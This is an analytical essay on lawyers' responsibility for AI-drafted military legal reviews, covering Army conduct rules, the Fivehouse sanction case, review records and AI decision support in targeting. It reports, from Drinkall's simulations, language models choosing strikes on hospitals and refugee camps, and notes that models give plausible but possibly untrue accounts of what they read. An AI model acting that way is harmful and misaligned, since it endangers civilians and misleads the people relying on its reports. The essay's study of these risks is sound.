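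### When a senior lawyer signs

In many offices a captain prepares the review and a more senior lawyer signs it. Under Rule 5.1, supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their subordinates follow the conduct rules, and appropriate efforts to ensure that they have the training and competence for their assignments. A supervisor is responsible for a subordinate's violation only if the supervisor ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and failed to act.

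A staff judge advocate who signs Novak's memorandum takes on more than this, because the advice becomes the staff judge advocate's own and the duties of competence and candor apply to it directly. The senior lawyer need not repeat all of Novak's work but does need to know what she did. Before signing, it would be sensible to ask her whether she read the whole file or the tool's summary of it.

Novak remains responsible for her part. Rule 5.2 protects a subordinate who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. Suppose the staff judge advocate tells her to skip checking the exhibits because the tool "never gets those wrong". Whether to check them is hardly arguable in a file that may lead to a reprimand, so the instruction would probably not protect her. She would have a better case if she were told to check only the quotations that affect a finding.

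### Is a drafting tool like a paralegal?

Lawyers often compare a language model to a paralegal, since both prepare work that the lawyer is responsible for. Rule 5.3, on nonlawyer assistants, supports part of the comparison, because its comment on assistants could also describe a model. Under that comment, lawyers should instruct and supervise their assistants and be responsible for their work product. Supervision should take into account that assistants have no legal training and do not face professional discipline.

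But the rule refers to "the person's conduct", and a paralegal differs from a model in ways that affect supervision. If a paralegal summarizes Private Dunn's statement, Novak can ask whether he read all of it. He will know, and he may admit that he stopped at page 60. If she asks a model the same question, it will generate another plausible answer, which may not describe what happened. The paralegal is also subject to the Army's conduct rules and has a career to protect. Over a year, Novak may learn that he is careful with dates but careless with names. What she learns about a model may no longer apply once the vendor replaces it, which can happen overnight.

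The comparison could also excuse the lawyer too easily. Rule 5.3 makes a lawyer responsible for an assistant's misconduct on the same narrow terms as Rule 5.1, which depend largely on what the lawyer knew. If an invented board decision counted as an assistant's conduct, Novak could say she did not know about it. It makes more sense to treat the draft as her own writing, and her failure to check the citation as her own lapse in competence.

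The Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals requires a lawyer admitted to the court to sign any filing that a non-lawyer signs on another person's behalf. The lawyer's signature separately attests that the lawyer supervised the other signer and that the lawyer "assumes responsibility for the content of the filing". When a model has written the draft, there is no other signer to supervise, but the lawyer is still responsible for the content.

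### Opinion 512 and Memo 26-01

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. *Legal Ethics & Artificial Intelligence in Our Dual Profession* (Cranston, 2026), a course outline for lawyers who practice before the highest military court, lists these duties as competence, confidentiality, diligence and communication, candor to the tribunal, and supervision. The association writes model rules but does not license lawyers, so the opinion is persuasive, not binding. The opinion lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. A lawyer could reasonably spend less time checking a list of exhibits than a finding of negligence.

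The Army has its own instruction for its lawyers, Policy Memo 26-01 from the Deputy Judge Advocate General. Cranston, an Army major who teaches at the service's law school, summarizes it in four points:

- Human review is mandatory.
- Controlled unclassified information, personal information and health information must stay out of unauthorized tools.
- Supervisors are responsible.
- Lawyers have a duty to understand what a tool can and cannot do.

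"Mandatory human review" goes further than earlier Army guidance. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) called for a robust review process that "may include the critical thinking skills of human expertise", which, read literally, made human involvement optional. Cranston's summary does not specify what the review must involve or whether the reviewer must be a lawyer. A paralegal who checked the draft for typos would be a human reviewer, but Rules 1.1 and 2.1 would still require a lawyer's judgment before the text became legal advice.

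The duty to know a tool's limits can be specific. For Novak, it might mean knowing which edition of Army Regulation 15-6 the tool searches, whether it processed all 84 pages of Brandt's report, and what she withheld from it. She does not need to know how engineers trained the model.

Lawyers in the other services have broadly similar duties, because each service has adapted the same model rules. The Semper Admin Portal summary of the Marine Corps' January 2026 message on AI includes an action item to confirm that Marines check AI output before using it in official products. This applies to supply reports as well as legal reviews, and does not require a lawyer to do the checking.

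### The Fivehouse case

Derence Fivehouse, a lawyer and retired Air Force colonel, represented himself in a lawsuit against the Pentagon over its limits on weight-loss drugs for some members of the military health plan. Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney who had worked in his office for 17 years, defended the Pentagon. In December 2025, Fivehouse asked the court to add material to the record of the agency's decision, and Renfer filed a brief opposing the request.

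Fivehouse pointed out that the brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed several cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina checked and agreed in its order of 7 May 2026, *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). The order describes problems with eight passages, all citing real decisions. One passage quoted the words "mere allegations" from an opinion that does not contain them. Another cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295, an error that someone with no legal knowledge could have caught by opening the opinion.

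Renfer first said that he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft, and called the error clerical. At a hearing on 10 March 2026 he read a statement taking full responsibility. He did not mention AI either time. He disclosed that he had used it only when Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers went through the false passages one by one. Renfer then said that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked, and used AI to catch up. The judge did not believe his account of the panic. Renfer said he had discovered the loss on 22 December, and he filed the brief the next day, although it was not due until 30 December.

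#### What the court held about the lawyer

The U.S. District Court held that a lawyer "is responsible for the authorities he presents to the court", however they got into the brief. Renfer argued that his conduct was unintentional because he had meant to check the text. The judge replied that Renfer had chosen to use AI and had told his legal assistant to file the result. By now, lawyers can foresee that these tools may invent authorities, so a lawyer cannot use his failure to check as a defense.

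The judge found that Renfer had acted "knowingly", a standard that is hard to meet when a lawyer may not have known that any particular quotation was false. The Army's conduct rules define the word as actual knowledge, which a court or disciplinary body may infer from the circumstances. The judge relied partly on Renfer's repeated silence about AI. An Army lawyer who carelessly signed an unchecked draft and admitted it at once might not have acted knowingly, but could still have violated the duty of competence.

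Because Renfer's underlying legal arguments were valid, the judge punished him under the court's inherent authority to protect its own proceedings rather than under Rule 11, which requires that the legal arguments in a filing have a basis in law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026) reports that Renfer told the judge he had "gained nothing" by inventing support for uncontroversial law, but this did not help him. A judge advocate should not expect a correct legal conclusion to excuse a false quotation either.

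The judge publicly reprimanded Renfer and would have imposed a harsher sanction if Renfer had not already lost his job and much of his reputation. Renfer told the court that he had decided to leave, but the order cites a news report that the Justice Department fired him the next day. The department's professional responsibility office was also investigating him.

For contrast, the order cites a federal public defender in the same district whose sentencing memorandum included cases invented by AI. She reported the error on her own initiative, and the court let her file a corrected version. A military lawyer who finds an error after signing has good reason to call the commander the same day.

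#### What it held about the office

The judge had ordered both Renfer and the US Attorney's Office to explain why he should not sanction them, but he reprimanded only Renfer. Renfer testified that the head of the office's civil division had found his first explanation appropriate. The judge did not credit this, seeing no reason to believe that Renfer had been candid with her. He added that Renfer would be responsible for the explanation anyway, because he had drafted and filed it.

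The US attorney, W. Ellis Boyle, apologized and said the office had told staff in a memo of 4 March to "personally verify each quote or proposition with your eyes" in a valid source. The office also required all its attorneys to take two courses on professional conduct by the end of the month. It took these steps after the judge had ordered it to explain itself. The order does not discuss what checks the office had before then, such as whether a second lawyer read briefs before filing, so it offers little guidance on how much supervision a legal office owes.

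The order does not bind military legal offices, and Novak's memorandum is not a court filing, but the reasoning about unchecked text seems to apply equally to her. She has no opponent like Fivehouse. The judge asked what would have happened if nobody had detected the false quotations, and noted that some judges lack the time to verify every citation. A battalion commander is even less likely to check citations.

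### Which records can prove a review

If Novak's review later turns out to be wrong, investigators will want to know what she did before signing. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), an August memo from the service's chief information officer, directs the owners of AI systems to capture prompts, outputs, revisions and feedback so that auditors can trace them. Those records could show part of what she did.

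The memo is not entirely clear about how much of this becomes an official record. One paragraph tells owners to retain all user interactions as official records, but the next tells them to identify which parts of an interaction qualify and to document their reasons. A legal office would be wise to settle this with its records staff before an inquiry begins. The memo says prompts and outputs can be subject to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts much privileged legal advice, but the office must be able to find and identify that advice.

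A complete log of the chat would still not prove that Novak reviewed the draft. It would show what she asked and what the model wrote, but not whether she read an exhibit afterward. Several kinds of record together would give a better picture:

| Record | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the lawyer gave the tool, and whether the request was slanted | Whether anyone checked the answer |
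| The lawyer's dated notes from before the draft | That the lawyer formed an independent view | Whether the details of the draft are correct |
| A list of sources opened, with editions and pages | That the lawyer could have verified the citations | Whether the lawyer looked for missing facts |
| A comparison of the draft with the signed text | What the lawyer changed | Whether unchanged passages were sound or unread |
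| The signature | Who answers for the advice | What that person did before signing |

Novak's note, "Condition of truck? Why inspect brakes?", would be some of the best evidence in her file. She wrote it before the model had produced anything, and it shows her own reasoning. The number of changes she made is much weaker evidence. A good draft may need few changes, and a lawyer who knew the office counted changes could easily raise the number by swapping adjectives.

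Records could also have helped in the Fivehouse case, where the judge tested Renfer's story about the lost draft against the filing deadline. A saved version history would have shown whether the draft had existed, and a prompt log when Renfer started using AI.

The office should keep the paperwork short so that it takes less time from the review. Half a page would usually be enough for Novak to record her provisional view, the sources she opened, anything she did not check, and the reason for her conclusion. She should write it herself, because if the tool filled in the form, the office could have a record of a review that never happened.

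### The argument for mandatory sign-off

The case for requiring a lawyer's signature on every AI-drafted legal review has four premises:

1. Clients cannot reliably judge the quality of legal advice.
2. Someone must therefore be answerable to them for it.
3. A tool cannot be answerable.
4. A signature makes a lawyer answerable in a useful way only if the lawyer could have checked the text.

If all four are true, a qualified lawyer should sign each review, and the office must give that lawyer the time, documents and training to check it.

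The first premise is the usual reason for regulating lawyers, and Cranston lists it among the purposes of the conduct rules. Commanders can tell whether advice was clear, arrived on time and answered the question. But Novak's commander cannot tell from a tidy memorandum that Brandt overlooked the brakes. The commander may never find out, or may find out two years later, when a board considers removing the reprimand from Reyes's file.

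The second premise is easier to dispute. People rely on many things whose quality they cannot judge, such as medicines and elevators, without a named professional approving each use. Instead, an agency tests the product or an inspector certifies it. The Army might likewise test a drafting tool thoroughly and answer for it as an institution, with no lawyer signing each review.

That would give commanders some protection, but an institution that has tested a tool can answer mainly for how often it fails. Novak's commander needs someone who can explain why this evidence does not yet support this finding, and who can change the advice on hearing that the truck goes in for repair on Monday. Reyes also needs a person whose reasons he can challenge. Institutional testing is a good reason to trust a tool more, but it does not replace someone who knows the file.

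The third premise seems secure for now. A model has no law license, and no one can discipline it under the conduct rules. It can generate an explanation of its draft, but it faces no penalty if the explanation is false. The vendor could be answerable under a contract and have to pay compensation, but it would still have no duty to give the commander candid advice.

The fourth premise limits the conclusion. If Novak receives a finished draft at 4:50 p.m., without the exhibits, and must sign by 5:00, the commander learns from her signature whom to blame but gets no assurance that the advice is sound. The argument supports giving her more time, narrowing the question, or telling the commander plainly that no lawyer has reviewed the matter, rather than asking her to sign under those conditions.

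### Does volume turn the signature into a formality?

An office with two hundred files waiting can easily start signing whatever the tool produces. At the 160 minutes estimated earlier for an assisted review with 20 claims, a captain could complete three reviews in an eight-hour day. If the office expects twenty a day, the captain has 24 minutes for each, or just over a minute per claim. The objection is correct about such an office, because its signatures would be nearly worthless.

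That is a reason to change the workload rather than remove the signature. Without the signature, the commander would have the same unchecked text and nobody to ask about it. A comment on the Army's Rule 1.3 says that lawyer and supervisor should manage the workload "so that each matter can be handled competently". A staff judge advocate who assigns twenty reviews a day therefore shares responsibility for the result. The office could limit daily reviews, shorten the drafts or decline to review matters that do not require a lawyer.

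Those choices have drawbacks. The Department of War's March memorandum says that commanders rely on "timely, competent legal advice", and a review that arrives after the decision is useless however carefully the lawyer checked it. A commander may reasonably prefer a limited opinion today to a complete one next month, and the lawyer can provide one if it states its limits. The lawyer must also be free to refuse to sign. A supervisor who treats every refusal as poor performance will soon receive signed reviews that nobody has read.

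### Does it blame the lawyer for the system's failure?

Mandatory sign-off makes it easy for an organization to blame the lawyer who signs. The service chooses the tool, a contractor maintains it, a supervisor sets the deadline, and a captain signs the memorandum. If an inquiry examines only the captain's conduct, the others have little reason to fix anything.

The conduct rules allow for a fairer result. The U.S. Army says discipline should depend on the circumstances at the time, including how willful and serious the violation was, and should recognize that lawyers often act on incomplete information. Rule 5.1 also gives supervisors duties. Each person should answer for what they could have controlled. Novak should answer for a misquotation that she could have found by opening Dunn's statement. If the Army's official publications site had given her the wrong edition of a regulation, most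 of the fault would lie with whoever maintained the site. If she had asked for the exhibits and her supervisor had told her to sign without them, the supervisor would bear much of the responsibility.

The Fivehouse order is a poor model for these shared failures, because Renfer had a week left before his deadline and was not candid about what he had done. An overworked captain who followed the office's procedure would be in a very different position. To learn from that captain's case, the office would need to examine its tool, training and deadlines as well as the captain's conduct.

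### Would sampling be enough for routine work?

In some work, people can reasonably check less over time. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system prescribe acne creams. A physician approves every prescription at first, later reviews prescriptions after the system issues them, and eventually checks only a weekly sample. A legal office might propose the same arrangement for its simplest reviews.

Sampling is easier to defend for the acne creams than for legal reviews. The clinic can limit the system to a short list of mild treatments, and a patient can see whether the skin is getting worse and can usually stop the treatment. An error in a legal review may harm someone who is not the client and never sees the memorandum. A reprimand based on a bad review can affect promotions for years before anyone questions it.

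A run of good results can also make a tool look more reliable than it is. A tool that makes a serious error in 3 percent of files still has about a one-in-20 chance of completing 100 in a row without one. Over the next 1,000 files it would make about 30 such errors, and checking one file in ten would miss most of them. That might be acceptable for standard replies about gifts worth a few dollars, but not for discharges from the service.

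Sampling can therefore work for narrow, low-stakes questions where the answer follows from a fixed rule and a mistake is easy to reverse. The office should make clear what the lawyer has adopted. A staff judge advocate could sign the standard answer and the conditions for using it, and take responsibility for both. Individual replies would go out as information from the legal office, without the signature of a lawyer who had never read them. Anything outside the conditions would go to a lawyer for ordinary review. In the Army, even this arrangement would have to comply with Memo 26-01, which appears to require individual human review of outputs, and sampling leaves most of them without it.

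## Legal advice on targeting when time is short

Targeting is the hardest case for attorney review. A lawyer who advises on a strike may have to answer within minutes, usually aloud, which leaves little time to check anything, and a wrong answer can kill people. Captain Novak, by contrast, could take another day over the truck accident if she needed one.

In a hypothetical case, a drone crew watches what looks like a rocket launcher drive into a warehouse at the edge of a town. A bakery shares a wall with the warehouse. The targeting team prepares a targeting package, a set of slides with images, coordinates, the proposed weapon and an estimate that the strike would kill three civilians. Analysts expect the launcher to leave in about 12 minutes. The commander asks Major Quinn, the legal adviser, whether the strike is lawful.

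If the package makes 20 claims and each takes five minutes to check, as assumed earlier for a written review, Quinn has time to check only two, and much of the skill lies in choosing which ones.

### The questions before a strike

Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a field artillery officer and law student, sets out the main rules from the Pentagon's Law of War Manual in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to civilians and must assess the available information in good faith.

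Each of the first three rules requires some looking up, some fact-finding and some judgement:

| Question | Retrieval | Fact-finding | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction: is the warehouse a military objective? | The definition; the no-strike list of protected sites | Was the vehicle really a launcher, and is it still inside? | Is the evidence good enough to act on? |
| Proportionality: would the harm be excessive? | The rule; who must approve a strike with this casualty estimate | How many people are in the bakery, and would the wall protect them? | Is destroying this launcher worth that expected harm? |
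| Precautions: what else could reduce the risk? | The manual's examples of precautions | Is a smaller weapon or another drone available? | Is it feasible to wait, and what might the launcher do meanwhile? |

Software is most reliable at retrieving information. A program can compare coordinates with a no-strike list in less than a second, and it doesn't need a language model to do so. Software can also help with fact-finding, but only with facts that someone has collected. For example, it can't count the people who entered a bakery through the back door if no camera covered that door.

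Proportionality is the hardest to automate because no rule sets how many civilian deaths the destruction of a rocket launcher can justify. Militaries do use casualty estimates to determine who must decide on a strike. In Afghanistan in 2008, an expected 35 civilian deaths reportedly sent the decision on an urban strike as high as the Secretary of Defense. But these thresholds don't determine whether a strike is lawful. Even a strike expected to kill three civilians can be unlawful if the launcher it targets turns out to be too broken to fire.

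Under the manual, the time available affects which precautions are feasible, and Ezekannagha concludes that a commander who plans a strike over several days must do more than one who is returning fire. But a shortage of time excuses only the precautions it rules out. If Quinn can get a second drone over the bakery in four minutes, the 12-minute deadline does not excuse a failure to ask for it.

Quinn will probably answer in a sentence or two, such as "No legal objection if the crew confirms the launcher is still inside and the bakery is empty." The commander can tell from the condition which facts the advice depends on, and therefore when the advice no longer applies.

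### Helping the lawyer and nominating the target

A tool that helps Quinn review the package affects what the lawyer knows about a proposed strike, while a system that proposes the warehouse as a target affects which strikes people propose, before a lawyer sees the file.

*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the target-nominating systems that the Israel Defense Forces have reportedly used since October 2023. Dorsey and Bo argue that such systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. They dispute militaries' frequent description of these systems as mere aids to a human decision. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that an autonomous military system may act faster than a commander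 can intervene. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems for targeting and found that both affect the human role in targeting decisions.

Palantir's Target Workbench falls between the lawyer's tool and the nominating system. It is for targeteers, the staff who build the package. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the program's optional AI can search data sources for signs that civilians or civilian buildings are at risk. Quinn might never open the program but would rely on what the targeteers found with it.

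Whether a legal tool can provide an independent check depends on what it can read. Suppose an image-recognition system labeled the vehicle a launcher, and every slide in the package repeats the label. If the vehicle was actually a crane truck, a tool that reads only the package will find no contradiction, because it is comparing copies of the same mistake. To be useful here, it would need to check the original video or tell Quinn that all the slides rest on one classification.

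### The VISIMO prototype

The best-documented attempt to build a tool for military lawyers dates from January 2022, when VISIMO (2022), a Pittsburgh AI company, announced that it and the US Military Academy at West Point had won a first-phase Air Force research award to develop a legal assistant for use-of-force decisions. Experts at West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, advised on the project. The tool was meant to combine text processing with image analysis so that judge advocates could review targeting packages quickly and correctly. VISIMO's chief data scientist called the existing, largely manual review a "bottleneck" that endangered American forces.

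Alex Heit, a VISIMO vice president, and Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, explained the idea in Federal News Network's *Military legal advisors are about to get a boost from artificial intelligence*. VISIMO wanted to train the system on targeting packages, which Heit described as slide decks and multi-page images, rather than on statutes or past legal decisions. The tool's output would be that under the applicable law "this is the right step, we verified that", rather than an instruction to "send the bomb", and a person would then decide.

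Heit's example was a strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital, apparently the American attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. He attributed it to a coordinate error that another review might have caught. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, gave a more complicated account that November. The aircraft's systems had directed the crew to an empty field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description of their target. A better review of the original plan would not have helped, because the plan was to strike a different building. But about a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched an entry on the no-strike list. Simple software could have detected the match, provided it checked where the crew was aiming rather than what the slides showed.

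#### Is "we verified that" support or advice?

"This is the right step" is a legal conclusion about a particular strike. Like the red or green rating described earlier, it is decision support when shown to the lawyer but a substitute for legal advice when shown to the commander. Sending the result "back to a human" does not determine which it is, because that human could be either of them.

VISIMO had not settled who would see the result. Heit spoke of advising "judge advocates and others" and said the output might appear on a computer, on a smartphone or as a pop-up on the targeting package itself. The pop-up is the riskiest option because, as Heit understood it, the staff review packages together as slides in a war room, so everyone there would see the result when the lawyer did. To object, Quinn would have to argue against the machine's approval in front of a commander who had already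 read it, with perhaps nine minutes left.

The word "verified" is also too broad. A tool can verify that coordinates match no entry on a list, but from a slide deck it can verify only that the slides describe the bakery as empty, not that it is empty. It is unclear who "we" refers to. If the commander asked how they knew, neither the software nor the company's engineers could answer for the conclusion.

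A safer output would report what the tool checked and leave the conclusion blank:

> The no-strike list has no match. The newest image is 40 minutes old. Slide 3 describes the bakery as closed, but slide 9 shows two people at its door.

This would be decision support even on the commander's screen, because it contains no opinion on whether the strike is lawful. It also gives Quinn the two claims to check first, about whether the launcher is still there and whether people are in the bakery.

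#### What became of it

In the January 2022 announcement, VISIMO and West Point were still looking for partners for a second phase. In the undated interview, Heit said that during that phase the company would want to identify the right targeting packages for training. Public reporting does not mention a second-phase award, a test result or a fielded tool. The military could have continued the work without announcing it, but nobody outside can say whether the tool would have caught a bad package.

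Both partners have since taken up other work. Federal Compass' *AI2C MRR UAS PROTOTYPE* lists a $3 million Army contract that VISIMO won in June 2025 for a drone prototype. The Lieber Institute is preparing a manual on how international law applies to AI in warfare, and the Naval War College and the Army Cyber Institute organized workshops in fall 2025 to help draft it. The Air Force District of Washington's 2026 request for legal AI concerns office files rather than strikes.

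### Finding the facts sooner

Nasu says that legal advisers have to absorb a great deal of information, sometimes in very little time, and that such tools could let them concentrate on the parts that matter. The aim, he says, is to make fewer honest mistakes, which the law already tolerates.

Suppose that, in Quinn's case, an aid group wrote to the headquarters two days ago that the bakery hands out free bread at ten each morning. It is now 9:50. The message is in a mailbox with thousands of others, and nobody will find it by hand in 12 minutes. A tool that found it could save many lives. It would also change the legal answer, because the estimate of three deaths was based on an ordinary morning.

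Ezekannagha goes further, arguing that using AI can itself be a feasible precaution because it lets a commander take more care in the same time. If the military has fielded a system that reduces uncertainty, a commander who ignores it or never learned to use it may fail the duty to assess available information in good faith. She does not claim that the law requires any particular technology or that commanders must accept its recommendations. She sees the greatest legal risk when someone accepts a recommendation as though the proportionality assessment were already done.

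She therefore attaches conditions. Units should check the system's inputs on a schedule and name a person responsible for them at each level. They should also specify who may approve changes to no-strike lists, casualty-estimation settings and the limits set by the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Operators must be able to edit the system's fire commands, because otherwise the system in effect decides on distinction and proportionality, whoever formally authorizes the shot.

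Her argument fits some targets better than others. She writes about counterfire, in which artillery shoots back at enemy artillery. An enemy gun is always a military objective, so the main doubt is whether it has moved. A warehouse is a military objective only while the enemy's use of it makes it one, and more information may not make that any clearer. She also argues from how the systems should work, and neither she nor Nasu cites measurements showing that lawyers or commanders make fewer mistakes with them.

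### Approval without understanding

Critics accept that software can find useful facts, but they argue that speed and opacity can leave a person formally in charge who no longer decides anything. Dorsey and Bo say that cognitive bias, system error and speed distort oversight. Automation bias does more damage in a war room than in an office because a lawyer with two minutes left has little choice but to trust what the software reports.

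*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, announced a hearing on these questions in Washington on 16 September. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reported that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The witness list did not include a serving military lawyer, who could have described how long a review takes.

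JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports that more than 200 civil society groups and advocates warned in June that a "human in the loop" risks "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed and scale. They called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in the steps leading to a strike. Craig Jones, who wrote a book about military lawyers, told The Innovator that AI compresses tens of thousands of hours of human work into seconds and minutes.

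In a March 2026 update on the war with Iran, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, put the number of targets struck at 5,500, according to a footnote in a report by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. If the campaign had then lasted 12 days, that was about 460 a day. At 20 minutes per target, legal review would have taken about 153 hours a day, or 13 lawyers working 12-hour shifts. A military running a large campaign could find 13 lawyers, so high volume alone need not reduce legal review to a formality, at least for targets planned in advance.

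The danger is that commanders will use the time saved for more strikes. If a tool cut each review from 20 minutes to 5, the same 13 lawyers could review about 1,840 targets a day. The lawyers would then work faster, but no civilian would benefit from a more careful review. Quinn's problem is different, because Quinn has only 12 minutes and 12 more lawyers would not extend that time.

Opacity is harder to fix with staffing. When pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Department of War said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. If the department cannot determine that, it will probably not be able to find out whether a tool showed the lawyer an old image, and neither the lawyer nor the vendor would learn from the mistake.

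Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". That wording clearly covers a system that nominates the warehouse, but less clearly covers a tool that finds the aid group's message and gives Quinn a reason to object. The case against nominating systems is strong, but applying it to the lawyer's tool requires the further assumption that lawyers will trust the tool too much when it finds no problems. That assumption is plausible, and nobody seems to have tested it on military lawyers.

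### Lawyers who cannot be reached

Both arguments depend on Quinn being present. Smith, an Army judge advocate who expects units in a large war to limit their radio signals, thinks the lawyer often won't be. The current chain runs from the sensor that finds the target to the lawyer in a command post, and then to the weapon. Smith wants to remove the transmission to the lawyer. Drafting and checking tools don't help if the lawyer can be reached only by a radio link that units avoid using.

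So the lawyer's work has to happen earlier. Smith proposes practical exercises and real cases in place of short lectures, legal training teams at major commands, and a revision of the Army's manual on legal support, which now concentrates on lawyers giving advice directly. One brigade commander, talking about the lack of a lawyer in his command post, told his judge advocate that if the lawyer did the job beforehand, "I can't think of a single LOAC question I'll have for you". (LOAC is the law of armed conflict.)

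This argument has considerable merit. Many targeting questions recur, and a commander who has assessed ten warehouses as targets in training will ask, without prompting, who or what is near the eleventh. Trained commanders can also apply what they learned without power or a network connection. The Article 82 duty to have legal advisers available covers teaching the troops, so training is part of the lawyer's job rather than a substitute for it.

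But training doesn't teach the facts about a particular target, and a commander who knows the law perfectly may still not know them. Smith also quotes an article in *Military Review* that calls for permissive rules of engagement in a large war. Such rules leave more to the commander's judgement when no lawyer is there to question it. The training program also needs lawyers, and Smith concedes that the corps may be too small to take on much more training and wants more people for it.

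Software could support part of Smith's plan. Before the fighting starts, lawyers could approve the no-strike list and write down the conditions under which a strike must wait. A computer in the command post could then compare coordinates with the list without sending a signal. The software would only make this comparison, because the lawyers would have made the legal judgements in advance. The list would become outdated as people fled from one building to another, so the commander would need to see its date.

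### Models that choose targets

Critics of military AI could cite the simulations in Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). In each simulation, the same language model played all six fictional countries in an air conflict. Over 14 turns, each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen were steps short of a strike, such as diplomacy, signaling and cyber operations. The other 15 were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as power plants and railway stations, and civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

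Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten in each of three regions, for a total of 90.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed from each other by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes. Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value based on three past attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average casualty value of the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

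Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns take 252 actions per simulation. Choosing at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so even LLaMA-3.1 avoided most of them. But a human officer who deliberately bombed one refugee camp would be a war criminal however many others he spared. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, and acknowledges that making half of the available actions strikes may have encouraged aggression. The casualty values are rough and useful only for comparing models. All three models are also well behind today's best.

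The simulations are weak evidence about a tool like the one Quinn might use, mainly because the task was different. The models played governments trying to prevail in a crisis and were not asked to review someone else's strike. The list also labeled each target, so the models did not have to work out that a target was, for example, a refugee camp. Quinn's tool would instead fail by missing the two people on slide 9, and how often a model chose civilian targets in Drinkall's game does not show whether it would find them.

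GPT-4o was among the top scorers on ARMOR 2025, the multiple-choice test of military rules, yet it chose a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. It did not reliably follow the rules it could recognize. A legal office can't infer from either result how well the model would read a targeting package.

Two of Drinkall's findings are still relevant to lawyers. Models behaved differently in identical scenarios, so replacing one vendor's model with another's may change the tool's errors. Harm also rose as the simulations went on. This may only reflect the worsening of the simulated war, but it is a reason to test a tool late in a long session as well as on its first package.

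### The facts in dispute

The three positions differ mainly over what happens in command posts, and less over the law. Supporters of the tools expect lawyers who use them to find more problems in the same 12 minutes, while critics expect them to find fewer because they will trust the software when it finds no problems. Smith's argument depends on how often commanders cannot reach a lawyer and how well trained commanders decide without one. He cites trends at the Army's National Training Center as evidence of where brigade lawyers are, but gives no figures on the quality of commanders' decisions. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what legislators should ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. A good question would be how long a legal review takes with and without software.

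An exercise could answer much of the rest. Testers could write 40 packages and plant one defect in each of ten, such as an old image, a person at a door or coordinates from the no-strike list. Some lawyers would review them with the tool and some without, spending 12 minutes on each package and filling an eight-hour day. Commanders with Smith's training would review the same packages without a lawyer. The testers would count the defects each group found and the lawful strikes each group wrongly held up, since a tool that flagged every package would catch every defect.

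On a second day, the testers could give the lawyers with the tool four times as many packages to review in the same amount of time. If the lawyers found the same share of the defects as before, the critics' fear about speed would look exaggerated. If they found a much smaller share, commanders would have a reason, based on the test results, not to use the time saved for more strikes.
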